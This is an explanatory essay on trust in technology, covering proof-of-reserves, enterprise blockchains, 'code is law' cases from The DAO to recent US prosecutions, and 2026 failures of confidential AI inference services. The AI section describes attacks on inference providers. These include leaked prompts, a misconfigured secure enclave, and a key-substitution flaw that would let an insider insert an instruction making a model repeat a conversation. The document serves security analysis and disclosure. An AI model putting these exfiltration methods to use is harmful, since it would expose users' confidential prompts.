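An exchange that is 3,000 bitcoins short can borrow them for the day of its proof-of-reserves snapshot, and every figure it publishes for that day will be true. The public ledger shows the exchange's wallets but not the loan contract. To find the loan, an accountant would have to examine the company's records and ask its lenders. The US regulator of auditors warned investors in 2023 that proof-of-reserves reports are not audits.

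An exchange could also leave some customers out of the tree. Suppose each customer independently has a 2 per cent chance of checking their balance. If the exchange drops 1,000 accounts, it is almost certain to be caught. If it drops 30 very large ones, the chance that at least one owner checks is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. The exchange would probably choose accounts that nobody had used for years, which would lower the chance further.

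A snapshot is also weak evidence of what an exchange will hold the next day. Martin notes that Binance's last snapshot before the theft showed more than enough coins to cover its customers' balances. There is no reason to think it was false. In late October, the company's ability and willingness to pay protected its customers, and the proof had never measured either.

### Blockchains for containers and shares

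From about 2015, technology companies sold blockchains to businesses that had no interest in Bitcoin. Only approved members could add records to these private systems, which usually had no mining and no currency. The sellers promised that competitors could share one set of records without having to trust each other.

A blockchain is good at checking facts that exist only on the blockchain, such as whether a bitcoin has been spent, because the ledger contains everything needed to check them. It cannot check how much coffee is in a container. If an exporter enters "20 tonnes" for a container that holds 18, the ledger will show who entered the figure, when, and that nobody has changed it since, but the figure will still be false. This inability to verify facts entered from outside is called the oracle problem. A sensor or an inspector can supply the weight, but then the buyer depends on the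 sensor's owner or the inspector.

IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched TradeLens, a blockchain platform for container records and documents, in 2018. Several of Maersk's largest competitors joined. In November 2022 IBM and Maersk announced that they would close it because too little of the industry had cooperated for it to support itself financially. The oracle problem limited what the blockchain could add, since members still had to rely on each other's entries, but it was not why TradeLens closed. The blockchain also did not settle who should control the platform. Schneier (2019), in *There's No Good Reason to Trust Blockchain Technology*, had reported that some companies distrusted the system because it was not theirs.

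In 2017 the Australian stock exchange, ASX, decided to replace CHESS, the system that settles trades and records who owns which shares, with one based on a blockchain. After repeated delays, a review by the consultancy Accenture found serious problems with the design. ASX stopped the project in November 2022, wrote off about A$250 million, and a year later chose a conventional product. In 2024 the Australian securities regulator sued ASX, alleging that it had told investors the project was on track when it was not.

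A share register has little of an oracle problem, because the law treats an entry in it as strong evidence of who owns the share. But ASX already kept that register under a licence and would have run the new one too, so its members did not need a system for people who cannot agree on a record-keeper. In many business projects, either the important facts lay outside the ledger or a trusted organisation already kept the record.

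Some private ledgers have lasted. JPMorgan uses one to move billions of dollars a day for its corporate clients, at hours when ordinary payment systems are closed. The clients trust JPMorgan, and the ledger gives them speed and a shared record, though an ordinary database might have provided both.

### Schneier, Werbach and the law

Schneier, a security expert, concluded from such cases that blockchains only move trust around, and De Filippi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a year later. Schneier wrote that if something goes wrong, users have no recourse and lose everything. He thought private blockchains were just databases with a list of people allowed to add to them. He also thought every application he had examined could have been as secure without a blockchain.

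Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, was more hopeful in his 2018 book *The Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust*. He distinguished trust between people who know each other, trust backed by the state, and trust in an intermediary such as a card company. He thought blockchains offered a fourth kind, in which people rely on a shared record without relying on any particular person who keeps it. He did not think blockchains could replace law. He thought they would be most useful where law and regulation support them, and that law could sometimes use the record.

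They disagree more about whether the shared record is worth having once people rely on institutions again than about how blockchains work. Stablecoins are the best test so far, because they combine a public ledger with a company that holds dollars. People use them to send money abroad and to save in dollars where the local currency is losing value. About $300 billion of them were in circulation by late 2025, so Schneier's view that only speculators, criminals and opponents of government money had a use for cryptocurrency now looks too strong.

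Their value, however, depends almost entirely on the company that issues them and its banks. A US regulator fined Tether, the largest issuer, $41 million in 2021. Tether had claimed to hold a dollar for every token, but it held enough on only about a quarter of the days in a 26-month period. In March 2023 USD Coin, the second largest, fell below 90 cents because $3.3 billion of its reserves was in Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. It recovered when the US government guaranteed the bank's deposits. TerraUSD, which relied on a trading mechanism instead of dollars in a bank, collapsed in 2022 and never recovered.

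Legislators have since put many of the issuer's promises into law. The European Union's rules for stablecoins took effect in June 2024. In the United States, the GENIUS Act became law in July 2025 and applies from January 2027 at the latest. It requires issuers to hold a dollar of cash or safe short-term assets for every dollar of tokens. An accounting firm must examine their reserve reports every month, and holders have a prior claim on the reserves if an issuer fails. These rules deal with the debts and custody that a proof of reserves cannot show.

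The Act also requires issuers to be able to freeze or destroy tokens when lawfully ordered to. Nakamoto wanted the opposite, and a court or government could misuse this power. But it is also why about half of the money stolen from Binance stopped moving within hours. Werbach's combination of ledger and law worked for that half. The thieves also held bitcoin and ether, which have no issuer to carry out such an order, and Binance's customers depended on the company to cover the remaining loss.

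## Code as law, from The DAO to the courts, 2016 to now

Stablecoin issuers could freeze part of the stolen Binance funds because they had kept the power to do so. In 2016, Ethereum users had to decide whether to take back stolen money on a network where nobody was supposed to have that power. Many opponents said that "code is law", a phrase that Lawrence Lessig, an American law professor, had used to make almost the opposite point.

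### Two meanings of a slogan

Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, observed that software regulates behaviour because it determines what people can do online. The internet's basic protocols carry data without identifying the sender or examining the content, which made it hard for governments to suppress political speech or stop child pornography. Lessig argued that people had chosen this design and that companies were already building others, although many people assumed the internet would always work this way. A website for adults could ask visitors to prove only their age, or it could use a system that also revealed their names, addresses and professions. In his view, programmers would protect privacy only if customers or the law gave them a reason to.

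He therefore wanted constitutional values to limit code, as they limit Congress. Lessig (1999), in *The Code Is the Law*, had already asked whether code regulates in the open and whether it advances values people consider fundamental.

Some blockchain supporters turned Lessig's observation into a rule that whatever a program on a blockchain permits is legitimate and nobody should overrule the result. They had in mind smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move assets by their own rules. Szabo, the critic of trusted third parties, had proposed smart contracts in the 1990s and compared them to a vending machine, which completes a sale without a shopkeeper. Two strangers can read a smart contract's terms before using it, and no judge can later favour one of them. But this helps them only if the program does what they think it does.

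### The DAO

Ethereum, which opened in 2015, was the first large blockchain designed to run smart contracts. In April 2016 people from Slock.it, a German start-up, launched an investment fund on it called The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation". It had no managers. Investors sent ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. In four weeks the fund raised about 12 million ether, worth some $150 million. This was about a seventh of all ether at the time.

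The DAO's website described how the fund worked, but under its terms the description was only meant to educate readers, and the code prevailed if the two differed.

An investor who wanted to leave could move a share of the money into a new, smaller fund. The program handled this in three steps.

1. It moved the investor's share of the ether to the new fund.
2. It paid the investor any profits due.
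3. It set the investor's balance in the old fund to zero.

Steps 2 and 3 were in the wrong order. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be another program, which runs when the payment arrives. An attacker could write that program to submit another request to leave. The DAO had not yet reached step 3, so its records still showed the full balance, and it moved the same share again. The attacker could repeat this many times.

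Programmers were publicly discussing this type of error in early June, and on 12 June Slock.it assured investors that their money was not at risk. Five days later someone used the error to move about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. The Next Web's *Blockchain is crappy technology and a bad vision for the future* (2018) calls The DAO the most scrutinised smart contract in history, and asks how an ordinary person buying an e-book could check a contract if the people behind a $150 million fund could not. In practice, the buyer would rely on the seller's reputation, as buyers do without smart contracts.

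The attacker could not spend the ether immediately, because the new fund's rules locked it in for several weeks. Volunteers used the same error to move most of the remaining ether out of the attacker's reach. Somebody claiming to be the attacker argued in a published letter that the ether was a lawful reward for using a feature of the code, and threatened to sue anyone who took it away. Nobody established who wrote the letter, but its argument was hard to dismiss under The DAO's own terms.

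### Whether to take the money back

Ethereum's developers first proposed that miners refuse transactions from the funds involved. They dropped this plan when programmers noticed that it would let anyone clog the network cheaply. The alternative was a hard fork, a change to the rules that older software rejects. The new software would make a single exception, moving The DAO's ether to a program from which investors could collect refunds.

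Supporters of a reversal argued that investors had put their money into a fund and everybody knew what it was for. The ether was still locked up, so a reversal would take nothing from anyone except the attacker. Without a reversal, a thief would own more than 4 per cent of all ether, on a network that already planned to let people who deposited ether approve blocks. Anyone who disagreed could keep running the old software.

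Opponents pointed to the terms, which investors had accepted when they sent their money. They also feared that if developers could move one person's coins without that person's signature, courts, governments and other victims would ask them to do it again. Some objected to who was deciding, because several prominent Ethereum developers had lent their names to The DAO as "curators" and some had invested in it. Curators checked proposals before money went out. People who had lost ether through less famous bugs had not been reimbursed.

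The evidence of public support was weak. In an online poll that weighted votes by ether, 87 per cent of the vote was in favour, but the voters held only about 5 per cent of all ether.

The change took effect on 20 July 2016, and most miners and exchanges adopted it. Ferreira writes in *The Myths of Blockchain Governance* that the developers "effectively rewrote history" and left the fraudulent transactions on an abandoned branch. The first claim fairly describes the effect, but the second is not quite accurate, because Ethereum's ledger still records the June withdrawals, followed by a July entry that the old rules would never have allowed. Bitcoin came closer to rewriting history in 2010, when its repair discarded the blocks containing the false coins.

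A minority kept the original chain going by running the old software, and within days an exchange listed its coin as Ethereum Classic. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same amount on both chains. The attacker kept the money on Ethereum Classic. That chain still exists, and its supporters still say that code is law, but its coin has always been worth far less than ether. The 2019 and 2020 attacks on it succeeded because so few miners had stayed.

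The case for reversal seems stronger in hindsight, because the further requests that opponents feared did not lead to further reversals on Ethereum. After the Bybit theft in 2025, some traders called for another reversal. Developers replied that the stolen ether had already passed into too many other transactions to be separated from them. The DAO's reversal had worked because a waiting period kept the money from being moved.

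Reversing a theft reduces G, the thief's gain in the incentive condition, to almost nothing, even if nobody finds the thief. None of the other technologies so far could do this, since a copied film or a leaked medical record cannot be taken back. But the power to reverse thefts can also be used to reverse honest payments.

American regulators also held that the law applied regardless of the code. In July 2017 the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, so federal law had governed their sale regardless of the terms, but the Commission chose not to bring charges.

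### Parity and Cetus

The next large request came from Parity, a company that made both Ethereum software and a popular wallet. Its shared wallets all relied on one program. After thieves exploited a bug in July 2017, Parity published a new version but did not assign it an owner. On 6 November a user became its owner, apparently while experimenting, and deleted the program. The 587 wallets that relied on it could no longer send anything. They held about 514,000 ether, worth roughly $150 million.

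Nobody had gained from the accident, so restoring the program would have taken nothing from anyone. In April 2018 a Parity employee formally proposed doing so. In a poll weighted by ether, 55 per cent voted against and 39 per cent in favour. Parity said it did not want to split the network, and the ether is still frozen.

The opposite decision came much faster on Sui, a blockchain that opened in 2023. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui, by exploiting a faulty overflow check in a library of mathematical functions. The thief moved about $60 million to Ethereum. Within hours, Sui's validators began to ignore transactions from the thief's addresses, which froze the other $160 million or so. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators who together hold more than two thirds of the deposited coins, so validators with just over a third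 can block it. A week later, validators and depositors with about 90 per cent of the coins backed an upgrade that moved the frozen money, without the thief's signature, to a wallet for repaying victims.

| | The DAO, 2016 | Parity, 2017 | Cetus, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | Theft | Accidental deletion | Theft |
| Amount at stake | About $50 million taken, from a fund of $150 million | About $150 million | About $220 million |
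| Could the network still reach the money? | Yes | Yes | About $160 million of it |
| Who had to agree | Miners, exchanges and users | Miners, exchanges and users | About 110 validators |
| Result | Reversed after a month, and the network split | Never reversed | Frozen within hours, moved within weeks |

The number of people affected probably explains this pattern better than the merits of their claims. Parity's customers arguably had the best case, since helping them would not have taken coins from anyone. But Parity's wallets held only about half of one per cent of all ether, much of it belonging to a few start-ups, one of them closely tied to Parity itself. The DAO held about a seventh, and its investors were a large part of a small community. By 2018 Ethereum also carried hundreds of other tokens, and a split would have duplicated each one and started an argument over which copy was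 real. On Sui, a hundred or so professional validators could settle the matter among themselves, with little risk that dissenters would start a rival chain.

### Who governs EOS

Ferreira, a finance professor at the London School of Economics, shares Schneier's view that blockchains have only moved trust around. He describes their governance as closer to technocracy than to democracy. His clearest example is EOS, a blockchain that raised $4 billion before its launch in 2018. Unlike Ethereum, it had a written constitution and elected officials. Its token holders elected 21 "block producers", who created the blocks.

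Soon after the launch, the producers froze several accounts that they linked to theft, although nobody had authorised them to. Critics called it "consensus by conference call". In 2019 the producers replaced the constitution. The existing one required a referendum on any change, with at least 15 per cent of tokens taking part, but Ferreira reports that turnout was 1.74 per cent. The software required only the approval of 15 of the 21 producers, so the new constitution took effect and, if code is law, was legal.

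The new rules left out the old ban on buying votes, and markets in votes appeared at once. Exchanges came to dominate the elections because they could vote with the large numbers of tokens they held for customers. By 2020 the two leading producers were casting 90 to 95 per cent of their votes for each other.

Neither low turnout nor high support reliably determines whether those in charge of the software get their way. Ferreira describes a proposal to change Ethereum's mining method that won 93 per cent in a community vote. It stalled after several financial projects objected and Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's best-known founder, let his doubts show, though he had no formal power to stop it.

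People who lose such an argument can leave with a working copy of the ledger, as a minority of Ethereum's users did in 2016, whereas shareholders who lose a vote cannot take a copy of their company. But Ferreira points out that it is hard to leave a network that everyone else uses. The low price of Ethereum Classic, the minority's copy, shows the disadvantage of leaving.

### "The code allowed it" as a defence

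The argument in the anonymous letter of 2016 eventually reached American criminal courts. The defendants argued that fraud requires a lie, and that a person who gives a program valid instructions has not lied to anyone. They did not make the broader claim that code overrides the law.

#### Eisenberg and Mango Markets

Mango Markets was an exchange on the Solana blockchain where customers could borrow against the value of their holdings. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg built up a large bet on its token, MNGO, by trading with himself through two accounts. He then bought MNGO on other exchanges from which Mango took its prices, and the price rose more than tenfold within about half an hour. Mango's program valued his bet at the higher price and let him withdraw about $110 million of other customers' money. The price then collapsed. This was a variety of the oracle problem in which the program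 received genuine market prices, but Eisenberg's own buying had produced them.

Eisenberg said publicly that he had used the exchange as its designers built it. He returned $67 million in a settlement with Mango's DAO, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case* (2025). The token holders voted to let him keep the rest and not to pursue him, but their vote did not bind prosecutors. In April 2024 a New York jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation.

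In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three convictions. He threw out two, for commodities fraud and manipulation, because Eisenberg had traded from Puerto Rico and prosecutors had brought the case in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of the third, wire fraud. The government had argued that by pressing a button marked "borrow", Eisenberg implied that he would repay and that his collateral was sound. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes the judge's reply that Mango had no terms of service: "There was just the word 'borrow.'" The program measured the collateral automatically, so Eisenberg had made no false statement to it.

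Under the ruling, a permissive program does not excuse everything. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court treated Mango's design as irrelevant to the purchases on other exchanges and judged those by their effect on the wider market. Prosecutors appealed, arguing that the judge had ignored important evidence and read the law too narrowly. The appeal was still undecided in early 2026.

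#### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who both studied at MIT, made $25 million in about 12 seconds in April 2023 at the expense of three traders. The traders ran bots that watch for pending purchases on Ethereum, buy the same token first and sell it at the higher price that follows. The brothers ran validators, and when one got its turn to add a block, they placed purchases of rarely traded tokens as bait. The bots spent $25 million on those tokens.

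Most validators use a program called MEV-Boost, which hides a block's contents until the validator signs it. DL News' *Court dispatch* explains that the brothers submitted an invalid signature, which the system accepted because of a bug, and this let them see the bots' orders early. They then replaced their own purchases with sales, leaving the bots with tokens that hardly anyone wanted.

The first trial ended in November 2025 without a verdict. DL News reported that some jurors had cried and many had not slept. The jurors had heard the lawyers argue over whether the brothers could be guilty if they didn't know their actions were illegal.

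At a hearing in early 2026, the defence compared the case to Eisenberg's, because neither Ethereum nor MEV-Boost had terms of service. The judge, Jessica Clarke, asked whether the penalty that Ethereum had automatically imposed on the brothers' validator for the invalid signature was not a rule. The defence lawyer called it only a "disincentive". The distinction matters for any system that enforces its rules by taking deposits, because if the penalty is a price rather than a fine, anyone willing to pay it may do what it penalises. A validator's deposit was then 32 ether, or about $60,000, which was small compared with what the brothers gained.

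Prosecutors answered that MEV-Boost's specifications showed it was meant to stop validators from altering blocks, and that its developers had fixed the bug within a day. The traders had testified that they would not have let their bots buy if they had known what would follow. Coin Center, a group that lobbies for cryptocurrency users, told the court that a conviction would impose an alien code of conduct on the people who run the network.

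On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she found that their transactions contained no false statements and did not take place on a regulated market whose rules forbade such conduct. She said she was not deciding whether they had acted morally or had broken laws they were not charged under. The Supreme Court held in 1977 that the government cannot appeal when a judge acquits after a hung jury, so their acquittal should be final. Eisenberg's acquittal is less secure, because a jury had convicted him and an appeals court could restore its verdict.

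#### Tornado Cash

The developers of Tornado Cash instead argued in their defense that they could not have stopped what their users did. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that pools deposits and lets each user withdraw to a new address. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the user made a deposit without revealing which one. Some people use it to keep their salaries or donations private, and North Korean hackers have used it to launder stolen coins. In 2020 the developers gave up their ability to change the main contracts.

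The US Treasury put those contracts on its sanctions list in 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law let the Treasury block property, but the judges reasoned that a program is not property if nobody can change it or keep others from using it. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the list in March 2025.

The developers themselves were easier to prosecute. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced one of them, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering. It held that he and his colleagues were responsible for a tool that worked just as they had designed it. He appealed. In New York, prosecutors stressed that another developer, Roman Storm, had helped run the website through which most people used the contracts and could have changed it at any time. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed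 money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. He asked the judge to acquit him. In early 2026 DL News reported that the court would hear his request in April and that he also faced a retrial.

### What is left for people to decide

In each of these cases, the software determined which instructions took effect and applied the same rules to everyone. Ethereum treated the withdrawals from The DAO like any others. People had to decide whether the result was a mistake, because the difference between a bug and a feature depends on what the program's authors and users meant it to do, and the program does not record that. Judges looked for evidence of that intent in specifications, terms of service and button labels, but found little, which helped the defendants.

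An exchange can make a conviction more likely by publishing terms that forbid this kind of trading. Those terms cannot recover stolen money, so many developers have also given up on contracts that nobody can change. Large smart contracts now often have a pause button or an upgrade key, usually controlled by a small committee. This settles in advance who can make exceptions, and the committee can stop a theft within minutes if its members are available. But it also gives thieves another target. In 2022 attackers obtained five of the nine keys that controlled Ronin, a service for moving coins between blockchains, and approved their own withdrawals of about $600 million. Ronin's staff discovered the theft six days later, when a customer complained that they couldn't withdraw funds.

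## AI services that promise nobody can read your prompts, 2024 to 2026

Ronin's customers could tell that money was missing, but people usually don't notice when their prompts leak, so customers of AI services have had to rely on the provider's promises. Many providers offer businesses "zero data retention", a promise not to store prompts and answers after processing a request. Since 2024 some have also offered private inference, which runs a trained model to answer each request inside a trusted execution environment. The customer can check the environment's attestation before sending anything. In November 2026 it emerged that services of both kinds had failed.

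### The path of one prompt

Suppose a lawyer asks a private service to summarise a confidential contract. Details vary between services, but Miller, who reviews them, and Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026) describe roughly the same steps.

1. Software in the protected machine creates a pair of keys. The secret key never leaves the machine and disappears if it restarts.
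2. The processor signs an attestation that covers the hash of the software and the public key.
3. The lawyer's app checks the signature, then compares the hash with those of the published code. Public logs keep a copy of the evidence so that others can check it later.
4. If everything matches, the app encrypts the contract with the public key and sends it, often through a company that resells the service.
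5. A program inside the protected machine decrypts the contract and hands it to the model.
6. The machine encrypts the summary with a key that the app supplied and sends it back.

The reseller holds the contract but cannot read the prompts. This protection depends on the app actually doing the checks in step 3, and the app often comes from the provider. Meta, for example, writes both WhatsApp and the software on the servers that WhatsApp checks. Bednar, a Slovak privacy activist, wrote a program that runs these checks on the customer's own computer for Venice, one such service.

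Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to do this with a GPU that has its own protected area. The GPU can decrypt the prompt, so the main processor only passes on data it cannot read. Or the main processor can decrypt the prompt and encrypt it again for the GPU, but then both chips need protected areas and the customer needs evidence about both.

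### Who offers private inference

Apple's phones can be strict in step 3 because Apple designed the phone, the original server chips and the operating system. In October 2024 Apple released a tool that lets researchers run the server software on a Mac, and it offers up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on the system.

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, but a server that summarises unread messages has to see their text. Meta's optional Private Processing feature does this work on protected machines that use AMD processors and Nvidia GPUs, so Meta depends on two chip makers whose designs it does not control.

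Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs have published a paper describing a design with three parties: the customer, the company that owns the model, and the company that runs the machines. The customer wants to keep its prompts secret from the other two, and the model's owner wants the same for its weights. The same hardware can protect both, which gives AI companies a reason to adopt it even if few customers ask for it.

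The paper says customers would benefit from being able to trace their data through the software and confirm that nothing saves or logs it. It treats this feature as optional, though it may be the one that matters most to customers. Without it, the data may still be safe, but the customer has to trust the model's owner. If a hospital sent records to an AI company's own model, the hardware would protect them from the cloud company that runs the machines, but the hospital would have only the AI company's promise not to save or log them.

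OpenAI published a technical paper on private inference before testing it in November 2026, but most ChatGPT users still rely on the company's policies for privacy. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use, reported in September that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented a private inference service. Google and Amazon rent out protected machines, but the survey found that customers who call a model through Google's Vertex AI or Amazon's Bedrock get no attestation for the answer. It estimated that if a regulator required protected inference within two or three years, companies could comply by adapting what they already have.

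The evidence about how private inference works in practice therefore comes mainly from Meta and from several small companies.

### What the auditors found at WhatsApp

Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system and found 28 issues, eight of them high severity. The firm's published account focuses on four gaps.

| Gap | What an attacker could have done | Meta's repair |
|---|---|---|
| The machine loaded some settings after the processor had computed the hash | A Meta insider could have added code that recorded messages, and the attestation would still have looked valid | Strict limits on what the settings may contain |
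| The hash did not cover the file that tells the operating system what hardware it has | The operator could have invented a device with access to protected memory | A start-up program that checks the file's signature |
| WhatsApp believed the firmware's own statement of its version | A machine with known flaws could have passed as repaired | A check against a certificate signed by AMD |
| The attestation contained nothing to show that it was new | Someone who broke into one machine once could have reused its attestation indefinitely | A random number from the user's connection in every attestation |

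The fourth gap let an attacker reuse an old attestation. The designers of the PC security chip had closed the same gap with a random number about 25 years earlier. Meta's repair prevents this reuse, but the TU Dresden researchers showed in July 2026 that an attacker could still relay a new attestation from a genuine machine.

Before launch Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones open and gave its reasons in an appendix to the audit report. It also restricted which processors WhatsApp would accept, as a precaution against physical attacks. Meta now publishes the identities of the approved machines in outside logs. Outsiders cannot yet fully rebuild the server software, so someone who reads Meta's code cannot be certain that the software identified by the hash was built from it.

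Trail of Bits found no fundamental flaw in the approach, but expected other services to have similar gaps. The audit led Meta to fix the serious problems before any user's messages were at risk. But WhatsApp's attestations would have passed every check in the app even without those fixes, and users of a service that skipped such an audit would have no way to detect similar problems.

### Two million prompts with planted secrets

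HD Moore, chief research officer of the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, found a way to test providers from outside. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported on about two million prompts that his team had sent to AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account. If anyone opened the link or tried a key, the team could tell which prompt it had come from.

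The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results. Intruders had broken into at least three providers, the earliest in mid-July, and none knew until the researchers told them. At one, the thieves took every planted request sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests the provider had rejected before a model ran, so the thieves were probably copying traffic as it arrived. In some cases they tried the keys within hours.

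Some stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag, but Moore said a privacy flag "doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." The provider may have kept its promise not to store them, because a thief can copy a prompt as it arrives.

Prompts also leaked without a break-in on one marketplace, which passes each request to the cheapest seller, because some sellers switched on logging and collected them. These sellers appeared to be individuals working from home. One, in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in to the researchers' servers with them. A seller who profits from stolen passwords can afford to undercut honest competitors, so a customer who always picks the lowest price is more likely to end up with a dishonest seller. At least one of the planted keys reached the marketplace through another company, which was forwarding some of its traffic there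 without telling customers.

Moore's team also found that systems at a Chinese AI developer, which it did not name, had opened links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to the developer's models. The share was about two thirds for requests marked as zero retention or no data collection. In one case, someone posted a planted link in a workplace chat 24 days after the team had sent the prompt, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. The team had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had a stored copy.

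If somebody uses a secret planted in a prompt, that is strong evidence that someone read the prompt, but an unused secret is only weak evidence that nobody did, because a thief might read business plans and ignore passwords. An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because security software often opens links automatically.

OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests on to many AI providers, responded on 22 November. It announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model) from its zero-retention list, some as a precaution. OpenRouter reported no break-in to its own systems and is adapting Moore's method for regular use. It had still not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind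 OpenRouter* (2026). Miller, relying on a post on X, says they were apparently Atlas Cloud, GMI Cloud and Phala.

### A protected machine with the protection off

Phala offers only private inference, so its appearance on that list reflected badly on the technology. Its hardware should have stopped this attack, but Miller reports that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers. The attackers also had to get through systems that the hardware never protected, in particular Phala's monitoring dashboard. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported that customers' traffic at Phala passed through software left in a development mode.

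The company ran the hardware in a way that kept it from helping, as DigiNotar did with its secure key module. Programmers need a bypass mode while building a system, and somebody has to make sure the mode is off before customers use the system.

A customer who checked the attestation might have refused to send anything to a misconfigured machine. But customers who reached Phala through OpenRouter's ordinary service first sent a readable prompt to OpenRouter, and their own computers never ran the lawyer's check in step 3. They may not have known that Phala was answering.

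OpenRouter had supplied most of Phala's traffic, between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, but sent none after 11 November. Browser makers similarly punish certificate authorities by cutting them off from users. OpenRouter lost little by dropping the three providers, because together they handled at most 0.5% of its traffic. Dropping a provider that many of its customers depended on would be harder.

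### An intruder inside the protected area

NEAR AI had its protection switched on when, between 6 and 8 November, an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program it uses to run models. One of SGLang's administrative functions can run code contained in the data sent to it, so it should require a password. NEAR AI had never set one. It relied on a separate program, a proxy, to block outside access to those functions, but a bug in the proxy let a request through.

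NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says the intruder could run code on one server and could have watched customers' requests, including confidential ones, as the server processed them on 8 November. The intruder also downloaded account details of about 100 users, as well as the chat histories and settings of 18 AI agents on an older system that had no protected hardware. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had read stored conversations from its private chat service. It replaced its passwords and keys and repaired SGLang on every server.

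NEAR AI acknowledged that confidential computing does not protect against a flaw in the software running inside it. The server had loaded exactly the program that NEAR AI published, so customers got no warning from the attestation. No chip had failed, and the attacker did not need the devices that researchers had built to tap or alter memory.

### What volunteers caught

NEAR AI publishes its software and settings, so outsiders could have found the weakness first. teemoon, a small company that makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed every version since July. In August it noted that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It did not notice that one of the functions could run code or that the proxy had a bug, and it later wrote that its audits had missed both steps of the attack.

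The missing password was reason enough to act, but nobody was obliged to act on teemoon's notes. An attacker could read the notes as easily as NEAR AI could, though there is no evidence that this attacker did.

Reviewers also missed a flaw in the encrypted tier of Venice, the service for which Bednar wrote his program. Venice passes prompts to a protected machine that Phala runs. The customer's app supplies a key for encrypting the answer, but sends it outside the encrypted part of the message, in a section that Venice's server rewrites every time. An insider at Venice, or someone who broke in, could therefore substitute another key and read the answers. A researcher who writes as KTibow published the flaw in November and added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, which would also expose the prompts. Miller does not report anyone using the flaw.

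Volunteers had reviewed the same code four times since March without noticing it. Miller acknowledges that he did one of the reviews and Bednar did two of the others.

Bednar had found other limits in August. The machine that received Venice's encrypted prompts assembled some of its software at start-up, so the attestation did not establish exactly what software was running. An administrator might have been able to add a remote login key without the attestation showing it. The settings allowed error logs that could contain fragments of failed requests. The machine also recorded whether the next machine in the chain had passed its check, but did not stop if that machine had failed. Bednar still thought the service gave customers considerably more evidence than an ordinary promise.

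Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these smaller services. In 2025 the firm zkSecurity examined dstack, a package that Phala and NEAR AI depend on directly and Venice indirectly. He also knows of no private inference provider that offers rewards for reporting flaws in this software. Larger companies can pay for such scrutiny, as Apple's million-dollar offer and Meta's audit show. A small provider's customers depend on people who review the code in their spare time and can stop whenever they choose.

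### Valid attestations for the wrong computation

A service can also pass verification without doing what the customer paid for. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) summarises an audit of six AI systems that used protected hardware. Kang's group at the University of Illinois conducted the audit and found nine recurring classes of failure.

- Verification could succeed although the model did not match the one the customer had approved.
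- The systems did not check the settings that control how a model writes its answers.
- Nothing showed that the attested processor and the attested GPU had worked on the same request.

Large models cost more to run, so a provider can profit by secretly substituting a smaller one. Suppose it charges $10 for a million tokens from a large model and spends $6 generating them. If it switches to a smaller model that costs $1 for the same number of tokens, its profit rises from $4 to $9. Customers might notice worse answers but would find it hard to prove the reason.

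Because nothing links the two chips, the GPU's evidence can be worthless. In 2025, TEE.fail used an Nvidia attestation from a different computer to pass off an unprotected AI service as protected. Every signature was genuine, and the customer had no way to see that the attested GPU was elsewhere.

Kang adds that an approved program could return the right answer and still write the prompt to a log outside the protected area. His group is developing software with mathematical proofs of how it handles data, so it has an interest in showing that attestation is not enough, but what happened at NEAR AI supports his point.

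### Promises without protected hardware

During the same months, several companies that backed their privacy promises with only a contract or a policy failed to keep them. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, disclosed that its supplier Fireworks AI had kept data despite a contract that required zero retention. Notion had a claim against Fireworks under that contract, but the people whose notes were involved had probably never heard of the supplier.

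MiniMax, a Chinese AI developer, acknowledged that its security monitoring had saved web links from prompts and opened some of them automatically. Some of the prompts had been sent with a zero-retention flag. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), from the Taiwanese site anoni.net, reports that MiniMax has switched the system off on the affected routes and deleted the links. MiniMax found no other disclosure to outsiders in the requests it examined, but Atlas Cloud, which resells its models, advised customers who used three of those models to treat any secrets in their prompts as leaked.

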